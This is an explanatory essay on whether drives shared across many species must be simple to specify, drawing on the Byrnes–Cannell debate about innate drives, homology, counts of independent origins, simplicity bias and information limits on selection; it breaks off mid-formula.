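# How to infer the complexity of animal motivations from behaviour shared across species

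## Stating the claim that a widely shared drive must be simple

In the study of animal behaviour, motivation means the internal processes that lead an animal to seek some things and avoid others. Observers cannot see these processes directly, so someone who watches one hen chase another from the feeder has to infer what inside the attacker caused the chase. Biologists often call such a process a drive when it is inherited and its strength varies over time.

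Many animals seek food, company, mates and rank. One could infer that a drive found in fish, crows and humans must be simple, or that it may be complex because selection has had hundreds of millions of years to elaborate it.

### Where the question comes up

The question came up recently in artificial intelligence research, when Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell disagreed over how many inherited circuits underlie human social motives. Byrnes studies the brain for what it may reveal about future AI systems, and Cannell writes on neuroscience and machine learning. Byrnes described the dispute in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. Both men see much of the human brain as a powerful learning system, which needs a reward function, a rule that assigns value to outcomes and so directs learning and choice. Byrnes calls the entries in that rule innate drives,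 such as avoiding pain and eating sweets. He expects many of them, while Cannell expects few. For social life, Byrnes guessed, without claiming precision, that Cannell had about 5 separate innate reactions in mind, while he himself would expect about 30.

Yet when Byrnes proposed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal program written for human readers), Cannell replied that this sounded reasonable. One of the two estimates covers only social motives, while the other covers the whole reward function. Still, it seems that two people can disagree widely about the number of parts and nearly agree on the length of the description, which are different measures of complexity.

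Cannell argues for few drives because he thinks most of what look like separate drives arise through learning, from a general desire for information and a general preference for keeping many options open. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and altruism. He and Byrnes also disagree over whether people inherit a drive for status. Byrnes still holds that there are more innate drives, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes a set of innate reactions and drives that underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

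### The argument in premises

Someone might hope to settle a dispute of this kind by pointing to all the other animals that share the motive. A limited search found nobody who spells that inference out for drives, so the version below is a reconstruction and belongs to no author. The nearest thing is a remark in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain what it does. According to the entry, people often describe associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another) as simple because it is so widespread: nearly all vertebrates have it, and so do some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. Put a drive in the place of associative learning and the reasoning runs like this:

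1. A behaviour appears in many species.
2. The same drive causes that behaviour in each of them.
3. What so many species have must be easy to specify.
4. So the drive is simple.

The first premise is mostly a matter of observation, but it depends heavily on how the behaviour is described. "Seeks company" covers both a herring that keeps its place in a shoal and a chimpanzee that grooms an ally. A looser definition includes more species, so a list of species may be long because of how the behaviour was defined.

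Observation alone cannot establish the second premise. Its usual support is parsimony, the preference for the simpler explanation. For example, Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* argues that because humans and apes behave so similarly towards others in distress, the most parsimonious assumption is that both share a single mechanism, perhaps as old as the mammals. This is reasonable for close relatives, but it supports the conclusion less than one might expect, because a shared mechanism need not be simple.

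Parsimony can also mean preferring either the hypothesis with the fewest mental processes or the one with the fewest evolutionary changes, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that these preferences can conflict. For example, because humans have sophisticated causal learning and chimpanzees are closely related to us, one might minimise evolutionary changes by assuming that chimpanzees have it too. But chimpanzees would then have more mental processes than if they had only associative learning. Someone who appeals to parsimony to argue that humans and apes share a mechanism may therefore be proposing a more complex ape mind.

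The argument depends most on its third premise, which moves from which species have a trait to how the trait works. Biologists have good reason to keep these apart. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: how it develops in the individual, what mechanisms cause it, what it does for survival, and how it evolved. A list of species that share a drive bears most directly on how it evolved, while calling the drive "simple" is usually a claim about its mechanism.

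Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist, attacked a similar inference in 1953. As Dhein reconstructs the objection in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, scientists found that a behaviour had one property associated with instinct, such as being widespread within a species, and inferred that it had the others too, such as developing in the same way whatever the environment. But these properties need not go together. Dhein's own, milder view is that finding one such property can properly suggest the others as hypotheses, as long as someone then tests them. On that view, the fact that a drive is widely shared could be a reason to look for a simple mechanism, but researchers would still have to test whether the drive has one.

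The available tests bear on different parts of the argument.

| Test | Premise it bears on | A result that would hurt the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Count how many times the behaviour evolved | 3 | It evolved once, so the long list of species reflects a single event |
| Estimate how much complexity selection could have built | 3 | Selection had ample room to build an intricate drive |
| Tell an inherited drive from a learned strategy | 2 | Animals acquire the behaviour in life because it serves some other drive |
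| Check whether one internal variable explains several behaviours | 2, and the meaning of "simple" in 4 | The behaviours need several variables |
| Fit models of hidden states and rewards | 2 and 4 | Simple and complex models fit the data equally well |
| Compare nervous systems | 2 and 4 | Different circuits do the work in different species, or one drive needs many kinds of cell |

### Three kinds of complexity

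An observer can record an animal's behaviour, such as its movements, calls, choices and time spent near another animal, but has to infer its drives. In 1918, the American animal psychologist Wallace Craig gave an early account of this difference, which Dhein summarises. Craig held that animals enter appetitive states, which agitate them until they receive a particular stimulus, and aversive states, which agitate them until a particular stimulus goes away. Learning can shape what an animal does while it is in one of these states. A hungry rat may run, dig or press a lever, and may get better at all of these, while the underlying state remains the same. So the variety of an animal's behaviour is a poor guide to how varied its drives are.

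Genetic complexity is the amount of selected genetic information, in bits, needed to specify a drive. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical letters, so it can carry at most two bits. It carries the full two bits only if selection maintains one particular letter there, and it carries none if any letter would work equally well.

Motivational complexity is the number of separate internal variables behind a set of behaviours, and the rules for combining them. It is low if a single variable, thirst, explains how much a rat drinks, how hard it will work for water and how bitter a drink it will tolerate, and higher if those measures vary independently.

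Neural complexity is the variety of cell types and connections that carry a drive.

These measures can give very different answers for the same animal. The sea slug *Aplysia* lays its eggs in a long string. It stops crawling and feeding, takes hold of the string with a fold of its lip, waves its head to draw the string out, and sticks the tangled mass to a firm surface. Injecting a mature animal with one hormone can set off egg-laying and much of this behaviour. The hormone is a chain of 36 amino acids, each encoded by three DNA letters, so its sequence takes 108 letters, or at most 216 bits, to specify. A model of the slug's motivation might need only one variable, the level of the hormone. But the hormone only starts the sequence of behaviour, and the nerves and muscles that carry it out take far more than 216 bits to specify. Whether the drive counts as genetically simple depends on whether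 those nerves and muscles are included, so anyone who calls such a drive simple ought to say whether they are.

Simple rules can also produce behaviour that looks elaborate. Adult meerkats bring dead or disabled prey to young pups and live prey to older ones, so the pups practise on animals they can handle. The adults can do this without a teacher's judgement of what each pup knows, because they respond to the pups' begging calls, which change with age.

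Learning widens the gap between the complexity of a reward and the complexity of the behaviour it produces. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received plus one for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. From that reward it learned to judge positions in ways that would take millions of bits to write down. An observer who inferred the complexity of the reward from the play alone would overestimate it by several orders of magnitude.

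In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AI safety*, Byrnes points to evidence that people have an inborn face detector in the superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem. On his account, it detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to match. Mice have what is in effect a detector of approaching birds, which responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. Both detectors are simple to specify. Byrnes expects human drives to involve a great many such items, so the complexity he has in mind is that of a long list. Showing that each item is easy to specify would not refute his view.

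### Shared by descent or evolved separately

Two species can share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology, or because each evolved it independently, which is called convergence. A cat's foreleg and a human arm contain the same bones in the same order because both species inherited them from an earlier mammal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* takes wings as the paradigm case of convergence. Birds and butterflies both have wings, but they did not inherit them from a common winged ancestor. The last common ancestor of a group of species is the most recent population from which all of them descend. For the horse and the donkey, it was a population of horse-like animals that lived about four million years ago.

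Scientific American's *Brains' Social Network Formula Dates Back Hundreds of Millions of Years* reports work by the biologist Hans Hofmann and colleagues on ancient circuitry that appears to take part in social behaviour across all vertebrates. If they are right, the last common ancestor of fish and humans already had a version of it. That would be evidence of the circuitry's age and shared descent, but it would not show how complex the circuitry was then or is now.

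The ribosome shows that something can be widely shared without being simple. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that read the message copied from a gene and assemble the matching protein, and every known cell has them. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the ribosome consists of more than 50 proteins and three RNA molecules, and the RNA alone is about 4,500 letters long. At two bits a letter, specifying the RNA takes at most about 9,000 bits, not counting the proteins. The true figure is lower because many positions tolerate a change, but the ribosome is still far from simple. More than thirty of its proteins have counterparts in every major branch of cellular life, so this complexity is not a late addition in bacteria.

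So the third premise is false as a general rule. A ribosome is not a drive, of course, and a defender could fall back on something weaker, that wide sharing makes simplicity more likely. Write $W$ for the fact that a drive is widespread, $S$ for the hypothesis that it is simple and $C$ for the hypothesis that it is complex. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid W)}{P(C \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid S)}{P(W \mid C)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(C)}$$

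The last fraction is the odds that a drive is simple before anyone looks at other species. Finding the drive in many species raises those odds only if simple drives are more likely than complex ones to become widespread, that is, if $P(W \mid S)$ is larger than $P(W \mid C)$. There is little reason to expect this for a trait that evolved once and that every descendant needs to survive. Ribosomes, for example, are intricate, but a cell dies without them. The inequality is more plausible for a trait that evolved many times, since simple traits presumably evolve more often than complex ones.

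A similar argument about empathy has the same difficulty. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge proposes that mammals did not need to evolve empathy as a special ability. In his account, a mammal's brain learns to predict reward and harm from its internal model of the world. That model represents "I am in pain" and "that animal is in pain" similarly, so a prediction learned for one carries over to the other. Millidge infers that essentially all mammals should show some empathy, and he cites how widespread it is as support. For example, rats that watch another rat receive shocks become more sensitive to pain, and rats will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also shocks a companion. Byrnes disputes the theory in *Against empathy-by-default*, though he grants parts of it.

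The rats' behaviour fits both Millidge's account and the hypothesis that an early mammal evolved a purpose-built mechanism for empathy and passed it down, so the behaviour's spread among mammals does little to separate the two. Crows may be more informative. Millidge counts them among the animals that comfort distressed companions, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. If crows developed this behaviour independently, it has at least two origins, roughly as one would expect if brains of a certain design produce it by default. But if crows and rats both inherited it from that ancestor, they are evidence of only one origin.

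## Counting how many times the behaviour evolved

As with comforting in crows and rats, many independent origins could be evidence that a drive is simple, but the number of origins may be far smaller than the number of species that have the drive. Biologists have standard methods for estimating how many times a behaviour evolved, though a recent disagreement over animal sounds suggests that the estimate can depend on a handful of species.

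### Placing a behaviour on a family tree

In *The origins of acoustic communication in vertebrates*, Chen and Wiens (2020) asked whether four-limbed vertebrates such as frogs, birds and mammals evolved communication by sound separately or inherited it from a common ancestor.

1. They defined the behaviour as sending signals through air or water to members of the same species.
2. They searched the literature on 1,799 species and scored each one as having or lacking it.
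3. They put the scores on a family tree whose branch lengths represent time.
4. They fitted a model in which lineages gain the behaviour at one constant rate and lose it at another.
5. For each ancestor on the tree, they used the model to compare how well "had it" and "lacked it" account for the scores of living species. An origin falls on a branch where the likelier state changes from absent to present.

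The fitted rates were 0.00049 gains and 0.00028 losses per million years, so a silent lineage would have about a 5% chance of gaining the behaviour in 100 million years. Parsimony, an older method, picks the history with the fewest changes. It treats all branches as equally long, as *Testing for a facultative locomotor mode in the acquisition of archosaur bipedality* points out, although a trait has more time to change on a long branch. Bollback's (2006) *SIMMAP* software draws many possible histories at random in proportion to their probability, which shows how uncertain a count is.

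Chen and Wiens concluded that sound communication evolved independently in most of the major groups, with origins about 200 million years ago in both frogs and mammals. Two years later, in *Common evolutionary origin of acoustic communication in choanate vertebrates*, Jorgewich-Cohen, Townsend and colleagues (2022) concluded that it evolved only once. Their full analysis places that origin about 407 million years ago, in the last common ancestor of lungfish and four-limbed vertebrates. They recorded 53 species, 50 of them turtles, from groups that most biologists had thought silent, and every species made a range of sounds. Adding just 14 species to the earlier data (12 turtles, a lungfish and the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand) reversed the earlier result. They argue that earlier work went wrong by treating a lack of recordings as evidence of silence.

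The newer result also has weaknesses. Jorgewich-Cohen and colleagues generally took a varied repertoire as a sign that the sounds communicate something, and they left out defensive hisses, which are common and might share the same origin. They also left out the ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most living fish. Sound communication may have evolved more than 30 times in that group, but they cannot rule out that those fish share the older origin too. Across the bony vertebrates, sound communication could therefore have evolved just once or more than 30 times.

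When a tree shows that a drive evolved only once, the number of species that inherited it doesn't indicate how hard it was to evolve. Even if a thousand living species have the drive, a single gain in their common ancestor explains why they all have it. Its persistence in so many species shows that lineages rarely lose it. This suggests that the drive is useful, but it could still be complex, as the ribosome is.

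### Deciding whether two behaviours are the same

These scores depend on first deciding whether a turtle and a frog are performing the same behaviour, which is harder than deciding whether they have the same bone. *On the hodological criterion for homology* quotes the anatomist Richard Owen, who defined a homologue before Darwin as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". This definition is hard to apply to behaviour because there is no organ to dissect. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, nevertheless held that biologists can compare behaviours with the methods used for anatomy, and in his 1973 Nobel lecture he called this the field's most important contribution.

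Anatomists usually judge homology by a part's position relative to other parts and by correspondence in structure. *Embracing the comparative approach* treats these criteria as ways to form a hypothesis of homology, which biologists then have to test. For a behaviour, position can mean its place in a sequence, and structure can mean the form and order of the movements. Odd details are better evidence of homology than useful ones, because selection could have produced a useful detail twice. Lorenz gave the example that many birds scratch their heads by lowering a wing and reaching a leg over it, though a more direct route is open. He took this to be a legacy of four-legged ancestors.

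*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* sets a stricter standard for saying that an ability arose early in some group. Diverse early branches of the group must have the ability, with homologous neural mechanisms that develop in the same way. Relatives outside the group must lack it or produce it by a different mechanism, unless the early members plausibly put an inherited mechanism to new use. The ability must also have been useful to the group's early members. The requirement about neural mechanisms is the main constraint, because a biologist can nearly always think of a use for an ability. Meeting it takes evidence beyond observations of behaviour.

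One objection is that behaviour does not come in units that match across species. Lorenz's units were fixed action patterns, which are stereotyped sequences of movement, and *On growth and form of animal behavior* objects that these are too idiosyncratic to compare. Gomez-Marin, Oron and colleagues (2016) tried a more general description in *Generative rules of Drosophila locomotor behavior as a candidate homology across phyla*. They gave fruit flies cocaine and measured how the flies moved into and out of immobility. The flies lost forward movement first, then curved walking, then rotation, and regained them in reverse order. The paper proposes that these rules may be homologous across very distant groups of animals. However, three items can fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the match would need to hold in much more detail.

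Homology also depends on how finely one describes the trait and which group one considers. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* notes that wings evolved separately in insects and birds but are homologous among winged insects. Broad labels for drives cause the same problem. Belzung and Philippot (2007), in *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective*, split anxiety into components and looked for each one across the animal kingdom and beyond. They found flight from danger even in paramecia, which are single cells, and giving up after uncontrollable shocks in dogs, fish and cockroaches. They describe the most widespread responses as conserved by evolution, but they infer this from the range of species that show them and do not reconstruct ancestors. Because a paramecium has no neurons, its flight cannot share a neural circuit with a rat's.

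Even a careful count of how many times a behaviour evolved may not show how many times a drive evolved. Flack and de Waal (2000), in *‘Any Animal Whatever’*, review three explanations of why chimpanzees let others take their food: to avoid harassment, to gain status, or as part of an exchange of favours. In nearly 7,000 interactions over food, a chimpanzee was more likely to share with another that had groomed it earlier the same day, and beggars received most of the aggression, rather than the food's owners. Flack and de Waal think this fits the exchange of favours best. Capuchin monkeys and humans also share food, but if they do it for other reasons, a biologist who scores "shares food" as present in all three species is treating different motives as one.

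### Whether shared behaviour means a shared mechanism

Three arguments about parsimony bear on this, and people sometimes cite them as if they all supported simplicity.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published a canon against crediting an animal with a complex mental process when a simpler one would explain its behaviour. If a fish gives way to a rival that beat it yesterday, an observer shouldn't credit it with a concept of rank, because a memory of that rival would explain the behaviour. Morgan didn't base the canon on simplicity, which he thought a poor guide to truth. An observer can't use the canon to conclude that the fish lacks the concept, or to infer how many inherited variables lie behind its behaviour.

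The primatologist Frans de Waal set evolutionary parsimony, which favours explanations in which a behaviour evolved fewer times, against cognitive parsimony, which favours the simplest mental explanation. Evolutionary parsimony supports the claim that humans and apes share a mechanism for empathy, because otherwise the same behaviour must have evolved twice. As with causal learning in chimpanzees, this argument supports a shared mechanism but does not show how complex that mechanism is.

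Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, asked when evolutionary parsimony favours a shared mechanism. He pointed out that wrongly denying an animal a faculty is as much an error as wrongly crediting it with one, so a blanket preference for denial needs some defence. He also used family trees to address the question. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both show a behaviour that monkeys lack, and mechanism M produces it in humans. If chimpanzees also use M, one change in a shared ancestor explains both species. If they use something else, two changes are needed, so parsimony favours M. But suppose monkeys also show the behaviour, using an older mechanism A. Then a single change from A to M is enough whether chimpanzees use M or A. It happened in the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees if they use M, and in the human line alone if they use A, so counting changes cannot decide between the two.

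Sober also used probability to argue that, given common ancestry, a mechanism in one species is evidence about its relatives, though his argument doesn't establish how strong that evidence is. As a toy model, suppose lineages gain or lose a mechanism with a probability of about 0.001 per million years, equally in both directions. Humans and chimpanzees split roughly 7 million years ago, so they would match about 99% of the time. Humans and crows, separated for over 300 million years, would match at most about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean that one species was no evidence about the other. De Waal's argument is therefore good for apes but weak for the long lists of distant species that make a drive look universal.

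### How much a number of origins can show

Suppose that biologists have settled the homologies and found 20 lineages that evolved independently, each starting without the drive. Suppose also that an easily evolved drive arises in any one lineage with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.02. If the drive arose in $k$ of the 20, the odds shift towards "easy" by the factor

$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{easy})}{P(k \mid \text{hard})} = \left(\frac{0.2}{0.02}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.8}{0.98}\right)^{20-k}$$

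Each time a drive evolved independently, the odds that it is easy rather than hard to evolve are multiplied by 10. Each lineage where it didn't evolve multiplies those odds by about 0.82. The last column of the table corrects for the fact that people usually ask about drives they have already noticed. Those drives must have evolved at least once, which rules out many hard-to-evolve drives that never did.

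| Origins in 20 lineages | Evidence | Evidence, given at least one origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 to 1 for "hard" | 14 to 1 for "hard" |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 for "easy" | 1.1 to 1 for "hard" |
| 5 | 4,800 to 1 for "easy" | 1,600 to 1 for "easy" |

Five origins are strong evidence, on either version, that the drive was easy to evolve. A single origin is evidence against this, even if the lineage that evolved the drive later produced a thousand species. Someone who counted those species as separate origins would multiply the odds by 10 a thousand times and become far too confident that the drive was easy to evolve.

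Conclusions based on the low counts can easily change. In the uncorrected column, going from one origin to two reverses the conclusion, and the turtle recordings show that a few species can change a count by more than that. Researchers also differ over how much evidence is enough. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, which reconstructs the beliefs of ancestral societies, requires a ratio of at least 7.4 to 1 to accept an ancestral state. The uncorrected ratio of 4.7 to 1 would not meet that standard.

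The two probabilities also depend on how long the lineages have existed. At Chen and Wiens's rate of gain, a lineage would need about 41 million years to reach a probability of 0.02 and about 455 million to reach 0.2. The same trait would therefore seem harder to evolve in young lineages than in old ones, so a fair count has to use lineages of similar age or adjust for the difference.

### Easy to evolve from a particular ancestor

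Even if everyone accepts a high count, "easy to evolve" only means easy from where those lineages started. A trait can evolve many times and still be complex, and eyes are the standard example. In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved independently at least 40 times and perhaps as many as 65. By the reasoning in the table, that makes eyes easy to evolve, yet the eyes of octopuses and hawks are complex.

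In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a gene called *eyeless* in the parts of fruit fly larvae that become legs, wings and antennae, and extra eyes grew there. When the researchers put the mouse version of the gene, *Pax6*, into flies, extra fly eyes grew too. Flies and mice must have inherited this gene from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, along with opsins, the proteins that detect light. Biologists use the term deep homology to describe how structures that evolved separately can depend on the same inherited genes. The ancestor need not have had anything like a modern eye, and *Pax6* may have had a simpler role in it, such as helping to build patches of light-sensitive cells.

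The number of origins depends on the level of description. Image-forming eyes evolved many times, but the genes that start building them share a much older origin. Something similar may be true of calls. Jorgewich-Cohen and colleagues note that all vertebrates have the nerve cells that drive vocalisation in the same part of the hindbrain, and they suggest "perhaps a deep homology" between the sounds of fish and those of land animals. If social circuitry is as old as Hofmann and colleagues believe, a new social drive might need only a few changes to it. Such a drive could then evolve repeatedly even though the whole mechanism behind it is complex.

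If a drive evolved many times, that is evidence that it needed little information beyond what its ancestors already had. This inference assumes that selection was no stronger than usual. When each small improvement increases fitness, selection can repeatedly produce a drive that needs a great deal of extra information.

### Whether random variation favours simple forms

The best argument for inferring simplicity from repeated evolution comes from mathematics. Mutations are random, but their effects pass through development, which works somewhat like a computer running a program. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) compares this to monkeys at typewriters. A monkey hitting random digit keys would almost never type "01" 500 times in a row. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey only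 needs to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which is far more likely. Forms that need only short instructions should therefore evolve more often than forms that need long ones.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, made this precise. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a random gene sequence, produces the output $x$. Let $\tilde K(x)$ be the approximate length of the shortest description of $x$, which they estimate by measuring how far a computer can compress it. Then

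$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the system but not on $x$. If $a$ is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling on the probability by a factor of about 1,000. For the folded shapes of RNA molecules 55 letters long, they estimated $a$ at 0.32, so ten extra units of complexity lower the ceiling only about ninefold.

The bound also relates the length of a pattern's description to its genetic complexity, which is the number of bits of genome needed to specify it. If one genotype in 1,024 produces a certain pattern, specifying that pattern takes 10 bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A low $P(x)$ therefore means a high genetic complexity. So where the bound holds, a pattern with a long description must also have high genetic complexity. The reverse does not follow, because the bound is only an upper limit on $P(x)$, and many patterns with short descriptions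 are also rare.

Simulations suggest that the bias can be very strong. Johnston and colleagues simulated square tiles that assemble themselves into shapes, as a model of proteins joining into larger complexes, and selected for shapes made of 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 such shapes had the same fitness, so selection cannot explain why the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. Real protein complexes show a similar tendency towards symmetry. In a model of the yeast cell cycle, the pattern seen in ordinary yeast was both the simplest the researchers found and the most likely to arise by mutation.

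Repeated evolution supports the third premise more than anything else in this section. If the same form keeps arising in separate lineages, its individual probability is likely high, and under the bound a high probability requires a short description. It is still an open question whether the bound applies to drives.

Dingle and colleagues state five conditions. The map from inputs to outputs must be nonlinear, with many outputs and many more inputs than outputs. It must not produce outputs that are simple but look complex to compression software, as the digits of pi do. Most importantly, the map must be simple compared with its outputs. When they built a map from a large grid of random numbers, some outputs were still much more likely than others, but the likely ones were no simpler than the rest.

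Brain development may meet that last condition even though it involves thousands of interacting genes. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, found the bias in a realistic model of how teeth grow, so an elaborate developmental process does not rule it out. Other obstacles look more serious to me. The theory covers shapes and patterns that researchers can write down and compress. It excludes traits such as height and eye colour, which have no meaningful description of that kind, and a drive whose strength rises and falls seems more like height than like the shape of a molecule. The theory also requires the same genotype to give the same result each time, which is doubtful for motives shaped by experience. Johnston and colleagues say that their argument may not hold for complex traits affected by many genes, which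 probably describes most drives. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the same bias in a computer model of simple branching figures, but predicts that clear evidence will be harder to find in real development.

The 2025 study also replaced the random genotype with an existing one, which is closer to how evolution works:

$$P(x \to y) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(y \mid x) - b}$$

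Here $\tilde K(y \mid x)$ is the extra information needed to describe the new form $y$ to someone who already has the old form $x$. As with the eyes, this is small when $y is nearly a copy of $x$, even if both are intricate. The study found that likelier changes tended to need less extra information in about 99% of cases in a model of the daily body clock, but in only about half the cases in a simplified model of protein folding, where it describes the evidence as inconclusive.

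The argument therefore gives some support to a narrower claim, that a drive probably needs little information to specify if it evolved many times, from ancestors that had little to build it from, and under no unusual selection. Few of the drives people argue about have evidence on all three points. Even if variation is biased towards simplicity, that bias need not decide what evolves. Dingle and colleagues note that experiments that disturb tooth development simplify teeth more often than they complicate them. Yet teeth appear to have grown more complex in most groups of mammals, presumably because selection favoured better chewing.

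## Estimating how much complexity selection could have built

If selection can overcome a bias towards simplicity, as it seems to have done with teeth, a drive that evolved only once could have become complex over the next few hundred million years. Whether that was enough time depends on how fast selection can add information to a genome and how much of that information a population can keep. Population geneticists have worked on both questions since about 1960, and their upper limits on the speed differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

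### What it means for selection to add information

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) introduces a measure of the genetic information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. In its example, half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and the blue-eyed ones survive a little better until everyone has blue eyes. Selection has then settled one yes-or-no choice, so it has added one bit. The measure also covers traits that vary by degree. If selection narrows the spread of body weights from about 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg, it has added another bit. Mutation supplies the variants and selection adds information by changing how common they are, so neither example requires a new mutation.

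Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define the quantity more generally. Imagine running a population's history many times over, with and without selection. Let $\psi(u)$ be the probability of an outcome $u$ with selection and $\varphi(u)$ its probability without. The information that selection has added is

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

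$D$ is again 2 bits for a position in the DNA where selection maintains one particular letter. Selection can also have a much weaker effect, such as raising the probability of the better of two possible variants at a position from 50% to 67%. That adds only about 0.09 bits, but a thousand such positions together add about 90 bits. This matters for drives because most of them probably depend on many genes of small effect.

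The outcome $u$ can be the make-up of a whole population, the DNA of one individual, or a trait. Hledík and colleagues show that a trait cannot contain more of this information than the DNA, and that the DNA cannot contain more than the population. Any limit on how fast a population gains information therefore limits how much can go into its drives.

### A limit from the number of offspring

Worden derived his limit in 1995. Suppose each pair of parents has $N$ offspring on average. In a stable population, about two of them survive to breed. Now take a combination of traits that a fraction $p$ of the population has by chance. At best, all the offspring of its carriers survive, so the combination becomes at most $N/2$ times as common in each generation. If it takes $t$ generations to spread to everyone, then

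$$p\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^{t} \ge 1 \quad\text{and so}\quad t \ge \frac{\log_2(1/p)}{\log_2(N/2)}$$

The combination carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single it out. Dividing those bits by the number of generations gives a rate of at most $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, where $N$ is the number of offspring per pair. This limit is 1 bit for a species with 4 offspring per pair and about 3.3 bits for one with 20.

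This limit covers the whole animal. Selection on the immune system, the limbs and the gut uses up part of it, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. Motoo Kimura, a population geneticist, argued in 1961 for a similar limit of about 1 bit in the time a population takes to double. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher organisms had gained around 100 million bits since the Cambrian began, more than 500 million years ago.

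Real rates could be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ or escape behaviour that needs 40 bits and gives its owners 20% more offspring. Only about one individual in a trillion would have all 40 bits right by chance, so the trait has to evolve in stages. Suppose there are ten stages of 4 bits, each giving 2% more offspring. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits for the first stage by chance, and with a 2% advantage those bits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten successive stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

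The derivation above assumes that parents pass on the combination whole, as they do in species that reproduce without sex. Worden argues that the same limit holds with sexual reproduction, but concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. He adds that the limit applies only in the long run. For example, if moles had switched off the growth of their eyes but kept the genes for them, their descendants could regain these complex organs in a few generations.

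### What recombination changes

In 1999 the Cambridge physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. In his model a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits.

1. The bits start at random, so the average genome has $G/2$ good ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$.
2. The population doubles and the less fit half dies. The survivors average about 0.8 standard deviations above the old mean, which is a gain of about $0.4\sqrt{G}$ good bits.
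3. The survivors mate. Each child takes roughly half its genome from each parent, and this mixing, called recombination, restores most of the spread between individuals.
4. Selection then has nearly as much variation to work on as before, and the cycle repeats.

Without recombination, selection uses up the existing variation and can then act only on new mutations, so MacKay's population gains only about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, a population with a genome of $G$ bits gains of the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 times Worden's limit.

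The two men were partly counting different things. In the first generation of such a population, the average genome gains about 4,000 good bits, but the chance that any one bit is good rises only from 50% to 50.004%. If the bits are independent, this is a gain of about half a bit of information for the whole genome, by the measure that Hledík and colleagues use. The large gains in information come later, when many small shifts have added up and most positions are close to certain. The model reaches that point in a few tens of thousands of generations, so MacKay's high rate holds as an average over the whole process.

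MacKay thought the results differed because individuals in his model compete with one another, whereas Worden's model gives each genotype a fixed chance of having offspring. Worden replied in 2022 that this makes little difference. He objected that MacKay had no measure of the information expressed in bodies and behaviour, and that fitness does not add up in the way MacKay's model assumes. Worden argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. A protein may not fold as well if one good letter is swapped for another. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one of its enzymes fails. In a brain, cells of one type may have to connect to a second type and avoid a third, and a single wrong detail could ruin the circuit.

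The objection about measurement is weaker now that Hledík and colleagues have supplied a general definition. The objection about adding is strong where one failure is fatal, but weaker where each gene has a small effect. A hundred improvements of 0.1% give 10.5% when multiplied and 10% when added, so for small changes a product is close to a sum. Worden writes that he can think of no way for recombination to speed up the spread of an existing variant, but in his own example ten stages spread one after another. If each stage were useful by itself, recombination could let all ten spread at once, which might take closer to 130 generations than 1,300.

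Which model fits better may depend on the part of the drive. Making an animal hungrier or more easily frightened could involve many genes that each shift a threshold slightly, as many genes affect height. MacKay's assumptions are reasonable for changes like these, but they are a poor guide to how fast selection could build a new circuit whose parts are useful only when they work together.

### A general bound

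Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not require fitness to add up. It holds for several standard models of evolving populations, with or without recombination, and it allows genes to interact. For a population of $M$ individuals, the gain in information per generation is at most

$$\Delta D \le k\,M\,\langle C\rangle$$

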